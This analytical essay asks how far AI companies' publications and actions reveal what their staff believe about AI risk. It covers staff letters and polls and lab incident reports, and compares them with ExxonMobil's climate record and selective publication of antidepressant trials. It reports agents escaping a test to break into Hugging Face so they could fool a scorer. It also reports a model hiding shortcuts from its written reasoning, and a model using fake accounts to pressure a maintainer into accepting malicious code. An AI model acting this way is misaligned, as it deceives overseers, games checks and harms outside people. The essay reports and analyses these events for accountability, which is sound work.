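The risk of an AI catastrophe can be low now and still be large over a decade. Suppose the chance is 1 in 50,000 in the first six months and grows by half every six months. The chance in each six-month period stays below 1% for the first eight years, but the total over ten years is about 13%. A company that published a risk report twice a year could call the current risk low for most of that time, while an employee who expected the growth to continue could honestly put the ten-year risk above 10%.

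The documents differ less than their headlines suggest. In February, Anthropic wrote that sabotage would become highly plausible if AI did major technical work with very little oversight. In October, it told investors that its models were writing a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It did not say that people had stopped overseeing this work, but it did warn, as Mills noted, that autonomous work could outpace people's ability to review it. Much of the reason for Hubinger's worry appears in Anthropic's own documents.

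The statements conflict over whether Anthropic should be building these systems. In February, Anthropic wrote that its AI development and deployment so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying among the leading companies let it do potentially beneficial things. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger did not side with Coxon on this and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. The two researchers agreed about the size of the danger but evidently disagreed about what to do.

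The cost-benefit claim, that society gains from Anthropic's existence, also deserves less trust than the sabotage rating. METR could examine the tests behind the rating, and Anthropic published results that weakened the rating. The cost-benefit claim depends on what competitors would have done if Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can test that, and everyone who approved the report had a stake in the answer.

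### Handing decisions to AI

Another dispute about staff beliefs followed a month after the prospectus. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think it should in many cases. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that letting it govern society was different from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

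Neither reply contradicts the report about employees. Anthropic described how it trains its current model, and a researcher can support that training while hoping that a later, trustworthy system will take over many decisions. The February report and Hubinger's posts give such a researcher good reasons to want human oversight now, since nobody can yet verify that a powerful system deserves trust. Amodei spoke for himself, and his answer is good evidence of his official position but weaker evidence of his private view. Few chief executives would say publicly that machines should rule people, especially six days after their company's shares began trading.

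The main weakness of the Axios report is the word "some", which could mean five people or a thousand. Employees who expect a transfer of power may also not all welcome it. Some may dread it but predict that competition will lead people to hand over control, while others may think people should hand it over, which would matter much more to the public. To find out how many employees hold each view, someone would have to ask the whole staff whether people will hand over control and whether they should, then publish the counts.

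## Staff letters and surveys: the July 2026 statement and the August 2026 poll

People who resign or post under their own names are a small part of any company's staff. To learn what the rest think, someone has to invite all of them to sign a statement or answer a survey. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, and two weeks later Anthropic polled its workforce.

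### What the signers asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop" technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

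The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development to exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. It is much easier to agree that such tools should exist than to agree on when to use them. A researcher who would slow down tomorrow and one who sees a 5% chance that the world will need to slow down both have good reason to sign, because the tools may take years to build.

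People with different views of AI risk signed the statement, and their signatures alone could not have shown those differences. The first-day list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Rohin Shah, who thinks catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen, and Jan Leike, who in January was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. It also includes Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

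The comments some signers added are more informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must slow it down to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wanted American support for the effort partly to protect "the liberties of the free world", which is a different worry. But only 76 of the 1,171 people who had signed by late July left a comment, and they may have had the strongest opinions.

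Politicians sometimes read more into the statement than it contains. In the press release *STATEMENT*, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) cited the staff statement while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The signers did not ask for such rules, though many may want them.

### Who signed

The list had 1,134 names or anonymous entries at the end of July 28 and later showed 1,171. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 "verified" signers on July 30, and Willison reported 1,324 in early August. So at least 85% of the 1,324 had signed on or before the day of publication, and press coverage added few.

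| Company | Signers on July 28 | Share of the list | Position of its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | The company endorsed the statement and its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | The company endorsed the statement and its chief scientist signed |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | The chief executive argued against the statement's outlook, but the chief scientist signed |
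| Others | 18 | 2% | Varied |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its 533 signers were about 10% of the staff, or slightly more if the company was smaller in July. OpenAI's 330 signers were also a small minority of its several thousand employees. A percentage for Google or Meta would mean little, because most of their employees don't work on advanced AI.

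The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the statement did not necessarily disagree with it. Some may not have seen it in time, some may avoid petitions, and others may have found it too weak. The signers also include people who are not researchers, such as a recruiter, an account executive and, at Meta, a content producer. The share of each company's alignment researchers who signed would be a better figure, but outsiders would need a staff list to calculate it.

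As of July 28, 24% of the signers (267 people) were anonymous. Outsiders can check a named signer against other public information, but they have to rely on the organisers to ensure that each anonymous entry is a different, real employee. The anonymity also suggests that these signers saw some disadvantage in being named, even though several of their bosses had signed. They may have been worried about their managers, or only about strangers on the internet.

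### What the employer's approval changes

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement by the time it had 1,224 signers. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, according to Fortune (2026). The day after publication, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

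Employees who sign something their chief executive has signed risk little and may even please their managers. Suppose 50% of worried employees and 25% of unworried ones sign at a company that approves, while 20% and 2% sign at a company that disapproves. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2 at the first company and 10 at the second, so a reader who starts at even odds should put the chance that a signer is worried at 67% and 91% respectively.

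A missing signature, by contrast, is stronger evidence when the company approves of the statement. With the same numbers, a non-signer has a 40% chance of being worried at the company that approves and a 45% chance at the one that disapproves. Non-signers at Anthropic are therefore slightly more likely to be calm than non-signers at Meta, though both figures are close to the 50% the reader started with.

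Meta comes closest to the second case. Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, signed even though Mark Zuckerberg had argued against the statement's outlook, and he added that frontier AI "will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks". This is good evidence that Zhao holds that view, but weaker evidence that junior staff felt free to agree with him, because a chief scientist is much harder to replace. We also can't tell from Meta's 62 signatures whether its staff are less worried than Anthropic's. They may instead have been more reluctant to contradict their chief executive, or the statement may have spread among friends who mostly worked at Anthropic and OpenAI.

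The companies' own endorsements committed them to little. They asked a government to help build tools that would apply to everyone, which does not oblige any company to slow down first. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it but would not pace its development alone. An executive could sincerely hold that position, but one who never intended to slow down could also endorse the statement.

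### The 2024 letter on SB 1047

An earlier staff letter had fewer signers but was riskier for some of them, because it supported a bill that OpenAI had publicly opposed the month before. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which would have required precautions against catastrophe. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Newsom vetoed the bill.

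A current OpenAI employee who signed in 2024 contradicted the company on a decision that was only weeks away. The bill would also have imposed duties on OpenAI, whereas the 2026 statement asked for research and diplomacy. One such signature is therefore stronger evidence of worry than one of OpenAI's 330 in 2026. Anthropic's staff risked less by signing in 2024, because their company had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and former employees risked even less.

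The companies hired heavily between the two statements, and employers' approval made the second easier to sign, so the tenfold increase in signatures doesn't show that worry grew tenfold. The worries also differed, since the dangers named in 2024 were mainly ones people could cause with AI, while the 2026 signers wrote about losing control of it.

### Anthropic's poll of its staff

A poll can reach people who wouldn't sign a letter. Anthropic asked employees in every department about the future of AI between August 9 and 12, 2026, and 1,334 responded. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those of 10,980 US adults, whom the polling company Morning Consult asked mostly the same questions. On questions about the future, all the staff and half of the adults answered about 2030, while the other half of the adults answered about 2027.

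| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
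| US economic growth in 2030, calculated from the median respondent's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Most staff predicted a US unemployment rate above 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% now, according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median employee expected that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

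Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so the figures depend partly on that model and are not opinions that anyone expressed.

A detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes differences in method that could affect the comparison. Morning Consult used volunteers from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population, while Anthropic did not weight its employees' answers. The researchers excluded members of the public who chose "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of respondents depending on the question. Employees had no such option and could only skip. Some who had no idea may have guessed, so the staff may look more certain than they are. Public opinion also moved quickly. In a second survey in September, 44% of US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery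 to be possible by 2030.

The 1,334 respondents were about 25% of the September headcount. If 91% of them expected a Nobel-level discovery and no other employee did, the true share would be 23%. If every other employee did, it would be 98%. Both extremes are unrealistic, and the real figure is likely to be high because people's views about Nobel prizes probably don't affect whether they answer a poll. A question about whether the company is behaving responsibly would be more easily skewed, because unhappy employees might be especially keen to answer it, or especially afraid to.

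That fear depends on whether employees think the company can trace their answers. An earlier staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name and later asked for their team and start date. This does little harm when the questions are about how often people use Claude, but employees who had to give their names would probably answer more carefully if asked whether the chief executive's safety plan will work.

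### What the poll left out

Anthropic's poll of 1,334 employees covered five topics: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. None of these topics was alignment or catastrophe, so the poll provides almost no evidence about whether employees think the company can control what it is building.

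The poll shows that staff expect AI to become able to do the work of building new models, but readers can't infer from the answers whether staff think that would be safe. Two employees might both expect AI to do 95% of this work by 2030. One may look forward to it because AI could then do most of the alignment research, which is Leike's plan. The other may dread it because people would no longer understand what their systems were doing.

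The omission of a question about extinction is weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding something. Economists wrote the report to explain disagreements about growth and jobs, and such a question would have been out of place. The company may also have had a legal reason to avoid one. It was preparing to sell shares, and if a poll had found that, say, 40% of employees expected a catastrophe, investors could have demanded to know why the prospectus didn't mention it. Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff worry more is still untested, although one extra question and a breakdown by seniority would have tested it.

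Anthropic ran the poll and chose to publish it ten days before its prospectus became public. The finding that people who build AI expect it to become enormously capable is good advertising for an AI company, though a forecast of 12% unemployment is less so. The report notes in several places that the answers are not Anthropic's plans or official forecasts, so even 91% agreement among employees doesn't make something the company's official position.

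### What independent researchers have found

Outsiders have asked AI experts directly about danger, but have seldom separated out the answers of staff at the leading companies. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording of the question. This shows that worry is common in the field, but the headline results combine university researchers with company staff, and many of the respondents had never worked on alignment.

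Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts and US adults in 2024 and interviewed some of the experts at length. The experts were far more positive about AI than the public, including about its effect on jobs, but both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax. Because Pew has no product to sell, its results help check the theory that AI companies' employees are optimistic only because their employers are. The results can't show how the views of people with access to unreleased models differ from those of other experts.

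Interviews can reach such people, but rarely enough of them. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, covers 17 interviews and revealed reasons and disagreements that a questionnaire would have missed. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because the last took place more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A survey that would answer the question

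Nobody needs new methods to find out what these researchers think. An independent organisation could send one questionnaire to all technical staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and repeat it every six months with the same wording. It would have to separate questions that company publications tend to run together:

- How likely is it that your company's current models will contribute to a catastrophe in the next year?
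- How likely is it that AI built by anyone will cause one in the next ten years?
- Could people align superintelligence if they had enough time?
- Is your company on track to do so before someone builds it?
- Does your company's latest risk report make the danger sound greater than you think it is, smaller, or about the same?
- In the past year, have you left a safety concern out of a text because you expected a reviewer to object?

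The questionnaire should define "catastrophe", for instance as the death of at least a billion people, and offer "don't know" as an answer. The results should show the whole spread of answers, not only an average. The last two questions would directly measure how far publications differ from researchers' beliefs, which close reading cannot do.

A commenter on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested, as a compromise, that outsiders write the survey questions and companies put them to their staff. The commenter was interested in how much AI speeds up research, and warned that asking what fraction of the work AI does is nearly useless, because having AI changes what work a company takes on. Careful outsiders would catch problems like that. But if the company collects the answers, employees may still worry about who will see them, and managers can decide not to publish.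 It would be safer for the outside organisation to hold the data and announce a publication date before anyone responds.

Each team's response rate needs to be public. If a company has 100 alignment researchers, half of them worried, and 900 other technical staff, a tenth of them worried, then 14% of the total are worried. But if 80% of the alignment researchers respond and only 19% of the others do, 23% of respondents will be worried. A reader could correct this error by knowing both teams' response rates, but not by knowing only that a quarter of the company responded.

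Results for small teams can expose individuals, since everyone in a team of six may be able to guess who the two worried members are. The survey could combine small teams or use randomised response, a method Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each person privately flips a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person holds that view. If 60% of all answers are "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 20%. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 300 respondents, its margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 4.5 points if everyone answers honestly without the coin.

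The survey should also include people who left in the previous six months, so that resignations don't look like a fall in worry.

Companies could refuse to take part, and their lawyers might advise them to. Anthropic could start with something much smaller. It already promises to show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. An outside evaluator such as METR could survey those employees anonymously, asking whether they think the published version overstates the danger, understates it, or gets it about right.

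## Labs reporting their own failures

Nobody has run such a survey, so readers still have to work from what the companies publish. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts of their own failures, which need explaining if the companies' publications are only public relations. How much credit these accounts deserve depends partly on who else already knew about the failures.

| Failure | When it happened | Who told the public first | The company's account |
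|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 | July 21, then a full report on August 26 |
| A training error made a Google model's written reasoning less candid | Before October 13 | Google | October 13 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a British government test | July 25–28 | The testers, August 4 | October 23 |
| Claude models got into other organisations' systems during four tests | Before July 30, one of them in January | Anthropic | July 30 and September 9 |

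California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents confidentially to a state office, but it did not oblige any of the companies to tell the public. Most of its incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

### OpenAI's account of the break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

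Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On July 19, an alert about activity on OpenAI's network led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face again on July 20 and learned that its investigation had already turned up one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI made its admission public the next day. That was prompt, but OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent when Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to it, so the admission is weaker as a statement against interest.

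In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It mentioned no earlier warning signs. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters reported three days later, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had taken a week to notice the activity. By the end of July, Fortune (2026) was describing "significant pressure" on the company to say more.

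OpenAI disclosed more at a security conference on August 5, where its staff revealed that the trouble had begun in May. Then, in the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The technical report, published the same day, contains a worse detail. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The blog post leaves this out and says only that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response in July.

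The blog post also says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have". OpenAI admits a fault in the first wording, but only that things might have gone differently in the second. Lawyers may have preferred the gentler word, since the report describes outside counsel as key partners in the response, or two teams may have written the two sentences. Either way, someone who read only one document would get the wrong idea of how harshly OpenAI judged itself.

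Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents and that its report was notably less technical than Hugging Face's. OpenAI did not answer her question about the prompt.

### METR's investigation as a check

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also filled part of the gap that Forlini noticed by reporting that the instructions had made clear that the agents should solve each task in one specified way.

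In its first account, in July, OpenAI wrote that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR disagreed. It found that the models had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This explanation is more worrying because developers rely on automatic checks to find out what their models are doing. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

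By August, OpenAI had moved most of the way towards METR's view. It wrote that most of the agents already had the right answer and were worried about the scorer, though it still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Readers have only OpenAI's word for the most embarrassing part of its account, which covers what its staff saw in May and June and the claim that the company's leaders did not understand it. METR could not check this part because the two organisations had agreed on seven questions that excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded.

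The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the agents' excuses uncritically. Any of its errors that the investigators missed probably make the agents' behavior look better than it was.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, it explained that it was aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced its judgment calls. METR stands by its findings, and readers can reasonably trust them, but the report's calm wording isn't reliable evidence of how alarmed its investigators were.

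The next investigation may find staff less helpful, since OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on this one.

### Google's training error

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 13, 2026) describes a mistake in a training run. Google had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded.

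Google's lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" in Nicholas Carlini's paper, which softened the wording but left the authors as concerned as before.

Google had no victim or outside tester to answer to, and no outsider has claimed to have found the error first, so its disclosure was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's. Google also had much less to lose, because the mistake harmed nobody outside the company and supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The disclosure also came out on the day *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new model, which gave most readers something else to look at.

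The figures are good evidence that Google's researchers take hidden reasoning seriously enough to measure it. Rohin Shah's first worry is AI whose reasoning people can't follow, so the post fits at least one researcher's stated view. But an engineer who expected everything to turn out well could have published the same numbers as a lesson in how to train models.

### Anthropic and the British test

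In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model went beyond the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

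AISI disclosed the incident in its *Incident Report* on August 4, a week after it happened. Willison dated the events to July 25–28, quoting AISI's technical paper. Anthropic emphasised testing in its response that day, saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Eleven weeks later, the company called its model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

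Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, but it did not have to use such a harsh phrase. It also counted in an unflattering way. AISI had reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, across several companies' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone, which is nine of 43, or 21%.

AISI (2026) published its own analysis alongside Anthropic's on October 23. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of being tested, in which case they might behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. Anthropic would benefit if the first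 explanation were true.

AISI also had a reason to draw attention to the model's faults, because it had switched on the internet access and conceded that its choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. But they did not put all the blame on Anthropic, and they reported similar results in other companies' models.

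Anthropic deserves more credit for the incidents it found itself. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of model behaviour, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure had shown every lab what to look for. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering files for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR thus improved the company's account before publishing anything itself. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

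Anthropic also gave METR better terms than OpenAI did. The agreement runs for eight weeks instead of six days, covers records from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Companies that report failures attract more attention than companies that publish nothing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on March 25, 2025, saying that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone could use the model for free.

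Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, on April 16, and a fuller one on April 28. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17, twelve weeks after the release.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking promises it made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Companies at the summit had agreed to be open about how they assess their models' risks and what role governments and other outsiders play. The signers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set deadlines for its safety reports.

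Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI. But it had given AISI the model only after releasing it. Google also didn't address much of the complaint, which was about when it told the public what its tests had found. Its best defence was that the model was labelled "experimental", but the label didn't make the model safer for the people already using it.

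The delay is weak evidence that Google was hiding something terrible. When the results came out, Google said the model had reached none of the levels of dangerous ability in its safety framework, though it had triggered an early warning about cyberattacks. Haste explains the delay as well as concealment does. But during the first three weeks, outsiders could not have known whether the missing results would reveal a serious problem.

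### Candour and worry

The disclosures of 2026 show that reviewers at these companies don't block all bad news. They are much weaker evidence of how worried the authors are, because researchers with different expectations about the future can still agree on what happened. Once an outsider has the facts, a company would also behave the same way whether or not it was worried.

OpenAI's August post comes closest to stating a belief. It calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says that models are approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". It is unsigned and gives no probabilities. Eleven days later, Jakub Pachocki published his doubts about scaling up at full speed under his own name. He presumably already had these doubts when the post came out, but it contains nothing like them.

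OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its researchers' beliefs than its writing. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold while it tested its safeguards, and said the work was costly and had delayed its research. But a company that wasn't worried about its models might have done the same because it feared regulators.

The messages OpenAI's staff exchanged on June 27, when they let the test continue, would reveal more about their beliefs than anything the company wrote in August, because the staff wrote them before anyone knew how the test would end.

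## ExxonMobil and antidepressant trials: comparing published and internal records

OpenAI has not released the messages its staff exchanged on June 27, and no outsider has systematically compared an AI lab's publications with its internal files. Researchers have made that comparison in the oil industry, using documents that journalists obtained, and in the drug industry, using a regulator's archive.

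### What ExxonMobil's scientists wrote

In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon documents about global warming, some of them almost 40 years old. ExxonMobil denied suppressing its research, released some of the documents along with a list of more than 50 papers by its scientists, and told critics to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Two researchers in Harvard's history of science department, Supran and Oreskes (2017), did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

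Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes gathered 187 documents, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from the New York Times. One researcher read each document and recorded whether its writers accepted that global warming is real and caused by people, cast doubt on it, did both, or took no position. Both researchers independently coded a random sample of 36 documents and gave the same overall answer for 89% of them.

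Doubting global warming was reasonable in 1980. The UN's climate panel concluded in 1990 that warming was happening and in 1995 that people were causing it. Supran and Oreskes therefore disregarded doubts about each conclusion in documents from the year the panel reached it or earlier.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Share of those that accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
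| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Newspaper advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

ExxonMobil's scientific papers largely matched its internal record. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it. Anyone who read its journal articles would have got a fair idea of what its scientists thought was causing the warming. But few people read them, and the median paper had only 21 citations. Millions could read the company's advertorials, and 81% of the advertorials that took a position cast doubt on human-caused climate change. In 1997 Mobil told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

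The 80% for internal documents represents only 16 documents and depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, 61% of the internal documents that took a position were mixed and only 17% accepted human-caused warming outright. A typical example is a 1982 Exxon briefing, which reported no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming yet, but gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In its advertorials, the company mostly printed only the doubts about warming.

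The scientific papers were a poorer guide to how much harm the scientists expected. Only 10 of the 72 discussed the effects of warming, because most were about research methods or ways to limit emissions. Inside the company, staff wrote that a melting Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by five metres and flood Florida. Most alignment papers similarly leave out how much harm the researchers expect from AI.

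One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, so they are much better evidence of his views than of his colleagues'.

### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, criticised the study in the same journal in 2020. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes his objections, but the outlet is a party to the dispute because it published many of the internal documents.

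His best objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes had compared internal documents mainly from Exxon with advertorials largely from Mobil, so the differences they found could mean that the two companies disagreed, not that either contradicted itself. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), they cited a 1983 Mobil report which warned, with many caveats, that warming could flood coastal cities. Their original study contains a better answer to his objection. In 1995 Mobil helped to write an industry group's primer that described the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that the role of greenhouse gases was unknown. The merged company also expressed doubt in 12 of the 16 advertorials from 2000 to 2004 that took a position.

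Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3% of the advertorials, and that Greenpeace had chosen them. Most of the rest had nothing to do with climate, but the complaint led Supran and Oreskes to search the newspaper's archive and examine 1,448 advertorials for a 2020 addendum. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% cast doubt on human-caused warming and 21% accepted it. The original sample had therefore made the company look somewhat worse than it was. Over all years the figures were 51% and 38%. Most of the later acceptances were indirect, such as discussing how to cut emissions without giving a reason to cut them.

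Finally, Swarup cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, who questioned how Supran and Oreskes had analysed the documents. They replied that ExxonMobil had paid her to write it for use in lawsuits, and that it had not been peer reviewed. Those are reasons to read her review sceptically, but they don't show that she was wrong. ExxonMobil could equally point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund helped to pay for the original study. It matters more that, by Supran and Oreskes's account, Swarup did not challenge any of their findings about the 187 documents.

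Another weakness is that nobody knows how well the 32 internal documents represent the rest of Exxon's files, because they are only the ones that journalists found or the company released.

### The antidepressant trials

Drug trials allow a cleaner comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has records of all the trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. It must state in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results and raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves.

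In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) looked for a journal article on each of the 74 trials in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants. The trials involved 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's judgment | Trials | In journals as positive | In journals as not positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
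| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

According to the published articles, 48 of 51 antidepressant trials (94%) had succeeded, but the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) successful.

Eleven trials with questionable or negative results appeared in journals as positive. In each, the drug had failed on the main measure the company had chosen beforehand, and the article's authors highlighted a different, favorable result. They left out the failed measure in nine of the articles and gave it less prominence in the other two.

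The missing and recast trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Each of the 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner's team combined all of that drug's trials, so doctors were right that the drugs worked but overestimated how well. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unwelcome results or journals had turned them down.

By these counts, a positive article appeared for 97% of the successful trials and 31% of the unsuccessful ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3, so a positive article was moderate evidence that a trial had succeeded. No article appeared for 61% of the unsuccessful trials and 3% of the successful ones, so a missing article was much stronger evidence of failure, with a ratio of about 23. Doctors could not use this evidence because they didn't know which trials had gone unpublished.

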